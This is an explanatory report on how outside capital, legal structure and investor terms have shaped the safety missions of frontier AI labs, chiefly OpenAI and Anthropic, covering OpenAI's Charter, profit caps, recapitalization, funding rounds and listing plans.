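# Mission and money at frontier AI labs, and the departures of safety researchers

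## The labs, their missions and the legal forms they use

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write prose, program a computer and answer questions in most fields. Frontier labs include OpenAI (maker of the GPT series), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and xAI. Training such a model means running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, and the chips, electricity and engineers are all expensive.

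Several of these labs began with a declared purpose other than profit. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, an organisation with no owners. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he and his co-founders started their company because they believed such a powerful technology should serve humankind, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Both labs have since raised very large sums from outside investors, and several people OpenAI relied on to make its AI safe have left. Observers disagree about how much the money contributed to the departures.

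### OpenAI's founding statement and Charter

On 11 December 2015, two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, announced OpenAI as a nonprofit research company that would advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). The founders reasoned that researchers with no financial obligations could concentrate better on a good outcome for people. The company would encourage staff to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were the co-chairs. They, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and a few others pledged a total of $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Musk actually put in $38 million during the early years, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously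 dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

OpenAI's founders originally wrote in their 2015 launch announcement that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015), published the day after the launch, and *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) both reproduce that wording. The copy now on OpenAI's website says "as possible", without "safely". The omission could be a web-editing error, and it doesn't support strong conclusions.

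OpenAI states its purpose more fully in its Charter, which Euronews (2026) dates to 2018. It gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and adds, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interest ahead of one's own, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. OpenAI then says that it expects to need substantial resources, and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. The founders had therefore recognised the risk of such conflicts a year before they created an entity to take money from outside investors.

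In the Charter, OpenAI also makes an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI has a lot of room to interpret the promise because it named no outside judge of whether a rival is value-aligned or how likely it is to succeed.

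OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026 as *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), keep the mission but omit the line about fiduciary duty and the promise to assist a rival. The closest they come to that promise is a passage in which Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that in 2024 OpenAI cut its mission statement from several sentences to one about AGI benefiting all of humanity, which no longer mentioned safety. Altman's principles still commit OpenAI to building safe systems and to research on alignment, so neither change amounts to giving up safety work, but both leave critics with less specific wording to hold the company to.

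### AGI, alignment and two kinds of harm

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns what a system can do in the economy and does not mention consciousness or humanlike thinking. It is loose enough that two careful people could disagree about whether a given system meets it, and OpenAI's mission and its promise to assist a rival both depend on the term.

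Alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave as people want them to. Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025) define it in roughly this way in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* and add that it is hardest when a system is meant to conform to human values and norms. Safety research is a wider field that includes alignment, tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model).

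Some people who work on the dangers of AI study present harms, such as biased outputs, misinformation and the environmental cost of training. Others study loss of control, in which a very capable future system pursues unintended goals and its makers can no longer correct it. Feldman and colleagues describe how Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two ethics researchers at Google, wrote a paper in 2020 on the present harms of language models. A manager insisted that the Google researchers retract it or take their names off it. Gebru said that she would resign later if Google did not answer her concerns, and Google treated this as an immediate resignation; she calls it a firing. Google dismissed Mitchell about two months later. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, worried about both kinds of danger, including misinformation, the effect on jobs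 and the possibility of AI "gone rogue".

The difference matters when interpreting resignations, because a lab can take one set of dangers seriously and neglect the other. OpenAI's public writing mentions safety far more than ethics. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted words in 424 articles on the company's website and found some form of "ethics" in only 16 of them. In 2024, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times and "ethics" 7 times. They conclude that talk of safety and risk crowds out the language that academics and advocates use for fairness and justice. However, word counts can't show what staff spend their time on, and "safety" in these articles also covers matters such as child protection, so a high count doesn't measure concern about loss of control.

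### What directors owe, and to whom

A board of directors governs each of the three legal forms that matter here. The forms differ in whose interests the directors must serve.

Nobody owns shares in a nonprofit, and its directors must use its assets for its stated charitable purpose. It may earn money and own a business, but it may not pay its surplus to insiders. OpenAI's articles of incorporation, as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, set its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and rule out "the private gain of any person". The letter's signatories were trying to stop a plan that would have removed the nonprofit's control over the business. They argued that the nonprofit's directors owe a special duty to the public, as its beneficiaries.

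The public cannot easily hold a board to such a duty. A charity has no shareholders to sue it, and its beneficiaries may number in the millions. American states therefore give the task to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate a charity, take its directors to court and object when it proposes to sell or convert its assets. OpenAI's board chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that before the company reorganised in October 2025, it talked with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for nearly a year and made several changes as a result.

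Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Under Delaware law, which governs many American companies, they may consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to the stockholders' benefit (Miller 2023). In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), eBay, a minority stockholder in the classified-advertising company craigslist, challenged measures by the two controlling stockholders that had cut its holding from 28.4% to 24.9%. The judge in the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors who choose a for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders, and that the "Inc." after the company's name "has to mean at least that". Many commentators have read the decision as settling that stockholder wealth is the only lawful goal of a for-profit company, according to *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017).

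The same rule gives little weight to harm to outsiders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) dismissed a suit by a stockholder in Meta, Facebook's owner, who wanted its directors to weigh the damage the company might do to the wider economy. Laster explained the stockholder's complaint with the example of a polluting factory. If a cheaper, dirtier process raises profits but harms the neighbours, the owners still gain. An AI lab in this form can pay for safety research where directors expect it to win customers or prevent lawsuits. Precautions that cost money and protect only outsiders are harder for them to justify. Laster noted, however, that a company can write different duties into its certificate of incorporation.

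A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with stockholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Delaware created the form in 2013 and made it easier for companies to adopt or drop in 2020, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

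Directors' duty to balance interests is weak in practice, and the Delaware Code does little to strengthen it. Directors owe no duty to the people whom the public benefit is meant to help. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if they are informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders may sue over the balance, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. OpenAI is still private and was valued at $852 billion in May 2026, so a 2% stake would be worth about $17 billion. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders unless its own rules require it to publish the report.

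A court first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe a private PBC that needed capital and accepted a financing in which two existing investors could raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, chiefly claiming that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better price. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The judge held that PBC directors must balance all three interests even then, and dismissed the claims. The ruling gives a PBC's board freedom to put its mission above the highest bid. It gives nearly as much protection to a disinterested board that favours returns, and it did not settle what would happen if stockholders accused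 directors of neglecting the public benefit.

The labs combine these forms. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls its business. That business was a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns, from 2019 until it became a PBC in October 2025. Anthropic is a PBC with no nonprofit parent. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors.

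### Shares, vesting and tender offers

A share is a fraction of a company's ownership, and young technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares or in options to buy them. These grants vest, meaning that the employee comes to own them in stages, and someone who resigns early usually loses the unvested part. Shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no public market, so companies arrange tender offers, in which employees sell some of their shares to investors. An initial public offering (IPO) lists the shares on a stock market, but insiders usually cannot sell until a "lock-up" period ends. When Anthropic listed, most existing holders accepted a lock-up of up to 180 days and the co-founders one of up to 365, but other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,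 but has pared gains since* (2026).

That listing, on 19 November 2026, raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI had moved first, with a confidential filing in June that Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. But by mid-September Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026 and said that safety and alignment came first, according to Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026). In November Brockman said he thought OpenAI would be ready in 2027, Reuters reported in *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

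### Two claims about capital

Defenders of the labs' course say that a safety mission needs frontier models, and that frontier models need capital. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that to be effective it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. When it announced its capped-profit company in 2019, it wrote that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing, supercomputers and staff, whom it hoped to attract with "startup-like equity". Taylor added in 2025 that the nonprofit's stake, and so its philanthropy, would grow with the business. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei said that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", and that the company would not bend to business pressure.

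Critics reply that capital changes what a lab does. Feldman and colleagues argue from OpenAI's history that its nonprofit mission helped it recruit leading researchers, but that commercial goals then pushed the mission aside, and most of those who defended it left or lost their positions. They conclude that the two kinds of goal appear incompatible. OpenAI's founders assumed something similar in 2015, when they said that freedom from financial obligations would let their researchers focus on human benefit.

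Both claims could be true, since a lab might need investors to pursue its mission and still be unable to keep the mission intact with them. People on each side also argue with more confidence than their evidence supports. Amodei's assurance is a promise about future conduct from the head of a company that had just sold shares. The account by Feldman and colleagues covers a single company that went through an influx of capital, rapid growth and a bitter leadership dispute within a few years, so it is hard to tell which of them drove people out.

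### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI announces its founding as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in commitments | OpenAI |
| 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter | Euronews |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces a capped-profit company under the nonprofit | Feldman and colleagues |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board removes Altman as chief executive; he soon returns | Feldman and colleagues |
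| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, co-leads of OpenAI's Superalignment team, leave | Feldman and colleagues |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI announces its recapitalization; its business is now a PBC | Taylor |
| 26 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes new principles | Altman |
| 18 May 2026 | A judge dismisses Musk's suit against OpenAI after a jury finds it too late | CBS News |
| 8 June 2026 | News breaks of OpenAI's confidential filing for a possible listing | Wehner |
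| 14 September 2026 | Fox Business reports that OpenAI will not list in 2026 | Revell |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq | CBS News |

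## Why donations could not pay for frontier AI, and what investors asked for

Donors gave OpenAI's nonprofit enough to run a good research institute for several years, but never enough to train frontier models in competition with Google. By the summer of 2017, its founders had concluded that donations would never be enough for that. Their emails from 2017 and 2018, many now public because of Musk's lawsuit, show how they reached that view and how they fell out over who would control a company with investors.

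### What the donors gave

Altman and Brockman originally planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). Musk urged them to announce a far bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. OpenAI announced $1 billion in 2015. By March 2024, the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, for a total of roughly $135 million, or about a seventh of the amount announced.

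Reports differ on how much Musk gave OpenAI. Fortune (2024) put the total at $44.6 million over five years, which fits OpenAI's "less than $45 million". At the 2026 trial Musk testified to $38 million, and AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives the same figure. Neither total comes with a breakdown. The higher one may include rent that the lower one leaves out, which would explain some of the gap, but this is a guess. Musk made quarterly donations and also paid for an OpenAI office building, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. His last quarterly gift, of $5 million, came in May 2017, but he paid rent until 2020, according to techyes' *I did say that i would commit up to a billion dollars*, a copy of The Verge's report from the trial.

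Musk says he stopped giving because he lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders. His withdrawal hurt more than another donor's would have, since he had offered to make up any shortfall. OpenAI's leaders say they realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars every year. At that rate, even the full $1 billion pledge would have lasted only months.

### How the founders came to think they needed investors

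Sutskever at first thought money was secondary. In a February 2016 email, he told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, that talented people produce ideas, and that massive clusters of computers "play a less important role". OpenAI published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), in reply to Musk's lawsuit.

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind and now attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. Previously, extra machines had let a lab run more experiments side by side but hadn't made any single experiment faster, so a university could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment across hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training), which let them run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a lab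 needed to be competitive had grown by a factor of between ten and a hundred.

A month later he proposed that OpenAI go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which he estimated would cost at most $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Donors could have paid for that. But Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, though he saw reason to believe that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build AGI. His forecasts from that summer should be read with some caution, since he also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. His $10 billion ceiling also looks too low now, because OpenAI has raised twelve times that amount in a single round.

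The founders then moved quickly towards a for-profit. After a meeting on 13 July 2017, Brockman noted that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. Eight days later he proposed that OpenAI remain a research nonprofit until the end of the year and become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018. In August OpenAI's system beat top players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

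In a January 2018 email, Brockman reported that reputable people he and Sutskever had spoken to showed some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. OpenAI was also losing recruits, "pretty much only" over pay. The founders had considered and dropped an initial coin offering (a public sale of newly created digital tokens). Brockman still wanted to "try our best to remain a non-profit", because he thought the moral high ground was OpenAI's biggest tool.

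OpenAI's founders feared falling behind rather than running out of money. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Musk replied nine days later that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

OpenAI published emails it had selected to show that Musk had once wanted a for-profit too. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is a fuller collection that adds messages released in the litigation. OpenAI's selection supports its claim that the founders sincerely believed a charity could not raise enough money. It is weaker evidence that the founders were right, because they based this belief on conversations with rich people and not on a serious attempt to raise billions in gifts. Still, it's hard to think of a donor who would have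 given several billion dollars a year to a lab with about 55 staff.

### The quarrel over control

The founders disagreed that summer about who would be in charge, though none of them objected to investors in principle. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half of the shares. He proposed appointing four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats between them, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. On 15 September 2017 his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose.

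Five days later Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. The proposed structure gave Musk a path to absolute control over AGI, and they did not trust his assurance that he wouldn't want it. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and had not pushed on control because they thought their own equity was good enough.

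When two of its founders made this admission, OpenAI had no outside shareholders and nobody had yet received a share. Both founders cared a great deal about the mission, yet they said the prospect of equity had made them less careful about who would govern OpenAI. That they recognized this and admitted it also shows that the effect can be resisted.

Musk replied that he had had enough. He told the others to do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations in the meantime. Musk later suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, "as its cash cow", in the words of an email he endorsed. The others declined, and he left in February 2018. A year later OpenAI announced its capped-profit company.

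### What investors put in

The sums that followed have no parallel in OpenAI's years as a charity.

| Date | Main investors | Amount | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | Microsoft | $1 billion | Microsoft also became OpenAI's cloud supplier |
| January 2023 | Microsoft | About $10 billion, by press accounts | Payment over several years |
| October 2024 | A group of venture and technology investors | $6.6 billion | Could turn into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years |
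| March 2025 | SoftBank and others | Up to $40 billion | Could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025 |
| March 2026 | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others | $122 billion | Valued OpenAI at $852 billion |
| November 2026 | Coatue, T. Rowe Price and others | $11 billion, the first part of a round of up to $20 billion | Valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion |

OpenAI's March 2026 round raised about 900 times as much as the nonprofit had received in donations. Amazon committed $50 billion of it and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Amazon rents out computing power and Nvidia designs the chips, so besides any gain on their shares, both can earn money when OpenAI buys more computing, even in years when OpenAI makes a loss.

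### How financing terms press on a mission

The October 2024 terms show how investors can put pressure on a mission without giving orders. Suppose OpenAI's directors had decided that the existing structure served humanity better, and had let the two years run out. By then the company would have spent the $6.6 billion, and the investors would have become lenders with a right to repayment. Because OpenAI was losing money, it could have repaid them only by raising more. The debt would have ranked ahead of new shares, so any new investor would probably have asked for the same restructuring or a much lower price. The directors could still have refused, but they might then have lost the business through which they meant to carry out the mission.

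SoftBank's leverage came from money it had not yet paid. A lab that expects $40 billion signs contracts and hires people on that basis. If it then loses half the money because its board missed a deadline, it has to cut its plans or quickly find $20 billion elsewhere. OpenAI announced its recapitalization on 28 October 2025, about two months before the deadline.

Investors got ordinary shares in place of capped interests, but after nearly a year of talks with two attorneys general, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the directors of the business. The deadlines therefore help explain the timing of OpenAI's restructuring more than the form it took. They concerned the company's legal structure, not its safety work, so they could affect safety only indirectly, through the weaker limits on profit or the need to keep growing.

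A high valuation adds to the pressure on managers. An investor who buys shares when the company is worth $852 billion makes money only if someone later values it at more, or if it pays out large profits. If growth disappoints, managers will find the next round harder to raise. OpenAI had this trouble in the autumn of 2026, when it had to lower both its target valuation of $1.5 trillion and the amount it hoped to raise, which was up to $30 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the change in mood to worries about spending on AI infrastructure and new obstacles to data centres after the American midterm elections.

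### Compute contracts and the need for revenue

Most of the money goes on computing power, which the industry calls compute. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, more than 4,000 times what donors ever gave.

A large data centre takes years to build, and the builder usually has to borrow. Lenders want a customer who has promised to pay, so a lab must commit long before it knows what its future products will earn. Oracle and OpenAI, for example, plan 4.5 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity in the United States, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. In November 2026 Oracle raised $20 billion, half in stock and half in debt, and then declared its OpenAI contract fully funded, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Oracle's shareholders and lenders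 now depend on OpenAI's ability to pay.

This kind of obligation is harder to escape than an investor's hopes, because a supplier can sue rather than just lose money on paper as a disappointed shareholder would. If a lab delays a model for safety reasons, its revenue may fall while its computing bills stay much the same.

OpenAI's revenue is large but does not yet cover its costs. It expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*, which summarises a Financial Times report of December 2026. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI put its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $50 billion, nearly $20 billion below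 what it had told investors a month earlier. Planning to triple revenue in a year leaves OpenAI little room to be cautious about new products.

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but only about 100 million people pay for OpenAI's services. The company bears the cost of answering everyone else, and advertisers are an obvious group to charge. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and a researcher, Zoë Hitzig, resigned over them. Advertising gives a company a reason to hold people's attention, which may not be good for them. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI in June, and that New York demanded records on subjects including advertising and user engagement and retention. The demand is not a finding of wrongdoing, and OpenAI says it is cooperating.

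Sales to businesses are another way to cover a lab's costs. Perez reports in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* that, according to Brockman in November, these sales now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, up from around 30% before. Business customers may care more than advertisers do about whether a model is reliable, so the need for revenue doesn't always conflict with safety, though it favors the kinds of safety that customers notice.

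### OpenAI's plans for a listing

A stock-market listing would open the largest pool of capital available and let early investors and staff sell their shares. OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing, shortly after Anthropic announced its own confidential filing (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*). By September OpenAI had turned to a private round instead. Investors were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*).

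Sky News Arabia reports that OpenAI has moved its listing to the first half of 2027. In early December the company was struggling to close its $20 billion private funding round, even at the reduced valuation, and had given investors more time. Some of them thought it might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion. OpenAI is also considering borrowing, but it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which could make loans more expensive. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* reports that the company wants the private money partly as protection in case the listing is delayed again.

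OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing is poor evidence that it put either safety or money first. Altman said in September that safety and alignment came before a listing, and that may well have been one of his reasons. But investors were also offering less than OpenAI wanted, so a company that cared only about its share price might have made the same choice.

### Does safety work need frontier scale?

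The Charter's argument that OpenAI must work at the cutting edge to be effective goes back at least to Sutskever's email of July 2017. The first item on his list of what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI was to have the best AI results each year. He compared the field to physics, where cleverness can't reveal how the universe works if the particle accelerator is too small. The same reasoning can apply to safety research, because some dangerous abilities may appear only in the most capable models, and researchers with access only to weaker ones would have to guess at them. A leading lab also has more influence over what other labs and governments treat as normal practice.

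Altman made a related argument to Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. He wrote that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. On this view, a careful lab that stays small does not slow AI development and leaves the important decisions to others.

Critics reply that the race creates the need for money. The founders' emails offer a good deal of support for this. Sutskever wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage" and a footing almost equal to Google's. Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change. Both men arrived at billions by looking at what a competitor could spend, not by working out what safety research would cost. Each lab that raises more gives its rivals a reason to do the same. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI tried to finish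 its autumn 2026 round before Anthropic went public.

In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI must not be willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", and that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. In the same email he called for custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020.

The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened if OpenAI had stayed small. One possibility is that Google and others would have moved just as fast, in which case OpenAI's spending gave people who worried about safety a say in how frontier AI developed. The other is that OpenAI's success drew in rivals and investors who would otherwise have waited, so it may have helped create the conditions that it now gives as its reason for needing money. Neither can be tested, but the second seems at least as likely, given how much investment followed ChatGPT.

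Even if safety researchers need access to frontier models, their employer may not need to own one. Outside researchers can test a model if its maker lets them, and a charity could afford to pay them. But they could not decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's founders wanted to make that decision themselves, so they needed a frontier model of their own, and donations could not pay for one.

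## How the limit on investors' returns worked, and what replaced it

In March 2019 OpenAI's leaders created a company that could take investors' money but would stop paying them once they had earned a fixed multiple of it. Any further returns would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected, if it succeeded, to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, so most of the proceeds would go to the nonprofit. In October 2025 it replaced these limits with ordinary shares. The nonprofit gets more under the new terms than under the old ones if OpenAI becomes a large company, but far less if OpenAI becomes the richest company in history.

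### The caps and the order of payment

Investors and employees joined the company as limited partners, and each agreed in advance to a cap on returns. The cap for first-round investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, was 100 times their investment. In an example TechCrunch gave on the day of the announcement, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would have received the other $2 billion. Few investments return a hundred times the money, so this cap would matter only if OpenAI did exceptionally well.

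OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds, as the risk fell. Microsoft, which invested that July, was not part of the first round, Fortune (2019) reported, so the 100-times cap did not cover it. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor, and by 2021 Altman was describing it as "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence. Microsoft's target return became public in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. In planning documents from early 2023, Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), Microsoft had aimed for a return of $92 billion on investments of about $13 billion, or about seven times its money.

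The nonprofit was last in line for OpenAI's profits. Global Venturing's *Tech's greatest deal had been YouTube by Sequoia* summarises terms that The Information reported for the 2023 deal with Microsoft. OpenAI would first pay back its earliest investors. Microsoft would then take 75% of profits until it had recovered its principal, and after that 49% until it reached its cap. If those terms applied to the figures from the trial, OpenAI would have needed about $17 billion of profit to return Microsoft's $13 billion, and about $161 billion more to pay it the remaining $79 billion under its cap.

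### How OpenAI loosened the caps

From 2025, Microsoft's $92 billion was to rise by 20% a year, on top of inflation, until OpenAI had paid it. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that Musk's lawyer said the sum would more than double in under four years. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that Microsoft had taken a risk and its return could also have been zero or negative. In 2023, journalists had written about a 20% annual increase, but OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged it, according to the forum post.

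A cap that grows by 20% a year may never be reached. One year's increase on $92 billion is $18.4 billion. If Microsoft was receiving 49% of profits, OpenAI would have had to make nearly $38 billion in profit in a year to stop the unpaid balance from growing, which is more than its expected revenue for 2026. The increases also gave the nonprofit a financial reason to hurry, because each year of delay raised the amount investors could receive before the nonprofit was paid.

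Under the 2023 agreement, the caps totaled $275 billion. That included $6.08 billion for the nonprofit, 100 times the agreement's $60.8 million valuation of the intellectual property it had contributed. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, objected that the nonprofit's share was only about 2.2% of the total, while Microsoft's was around 15 times as large. His percentage leaves out the nonprofit's right to everything above $275 billion, which was by far its most valuable asset if OpenAI did very well. His point that yearly increases in the caps would reduce that remainder is stronger.

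### Ordinary shares and a warrant

Since the recapitalization of October 2025, every owner has held the same kind of stock, with no order of payment and no cap on returns. The OpenAI Foundation received a 26% stake in OpenAI Group PBC, then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The Foundation kept control of the business through special voting rights, which don't depend on the size of its stake.

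Microsoft's shares in OpenAI were worth about $135 billion on the first day under the new terms. Its limit under the old terms, after one increase of 20%, would have been about $110 billion plus inflation, and OpenAI would have had to earn the profits first. On paper, Microsoft's stake was therefore already worth more than the old limit, though the investors who set the share price probably expected the caps to be removed.

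These percentages fall when OpenAI sells new shares. OpenAI says Microsoft would have held 32.5% without the funding rounds shortly before the recapitalization. The Foundation's stake should shrink in the same way unless it has some protection that OpenAI has not described. If the $852 billion valuation of March 2026 includes the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in that round, the Foundation's 26% stake would have dropped to about 22%, worth $190 billion. At the trial, OpenAI's representatives put the stake at close to $200 billion.

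The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a price set now. Suppose a warrant covers 300 shares at $100 each. If the shares trade at $90 when it expires, the warrant is worthless. If they trade at $150, it is worth $15,000, and the company could settle it by handing over 100 shares.

OpenAI's warrant gives the Foundation shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above that level at expiry, the more shares the Foundation gets. A tenfold rise in the company's valuation would not be enough if part of it came from selling new shares. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* notes that OpenAI did not state how much equity the warrant could bring, but cites a report in The Information that the Foundation might receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars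 at a valuation of $5 trillion.

### Comparing the two claims

Let V be all the money that OpenAI distributes to its owners over its life, and C the sum of all the caps. Before the warrant and dilution, the nonprofit's claims are:

- Old claim: V − C if V is greater than C, and otherwise nothing
- New claim: 0.26V

The two are equal when V − C = 0.26V, so V = C/0.74, or about 1.35 times C. The nonprofit is better off with shares if V is below that point, but would have received more from the old claim if V is above it. The table uses C = $1 trillion only as an illustration.

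| Total distributed (V) | Nonprofit, old terms | Foundation, new terms | Everyone else, old terms | Everyone else, new terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $130 billion | $500 billion | $370 billion |
| $0.85 trillion | Nothing | $221 billion | $850 billion | $629 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion | $1 trillion | About $1 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion | $1 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
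| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $1 trillion | $7.4 trillion |

"Nothing" is a slight simplification, because the nonprofit had its own small capped claim. That claim, 2.2% of C, would be worth at most $22 billion in this example, too little to change the comparison.

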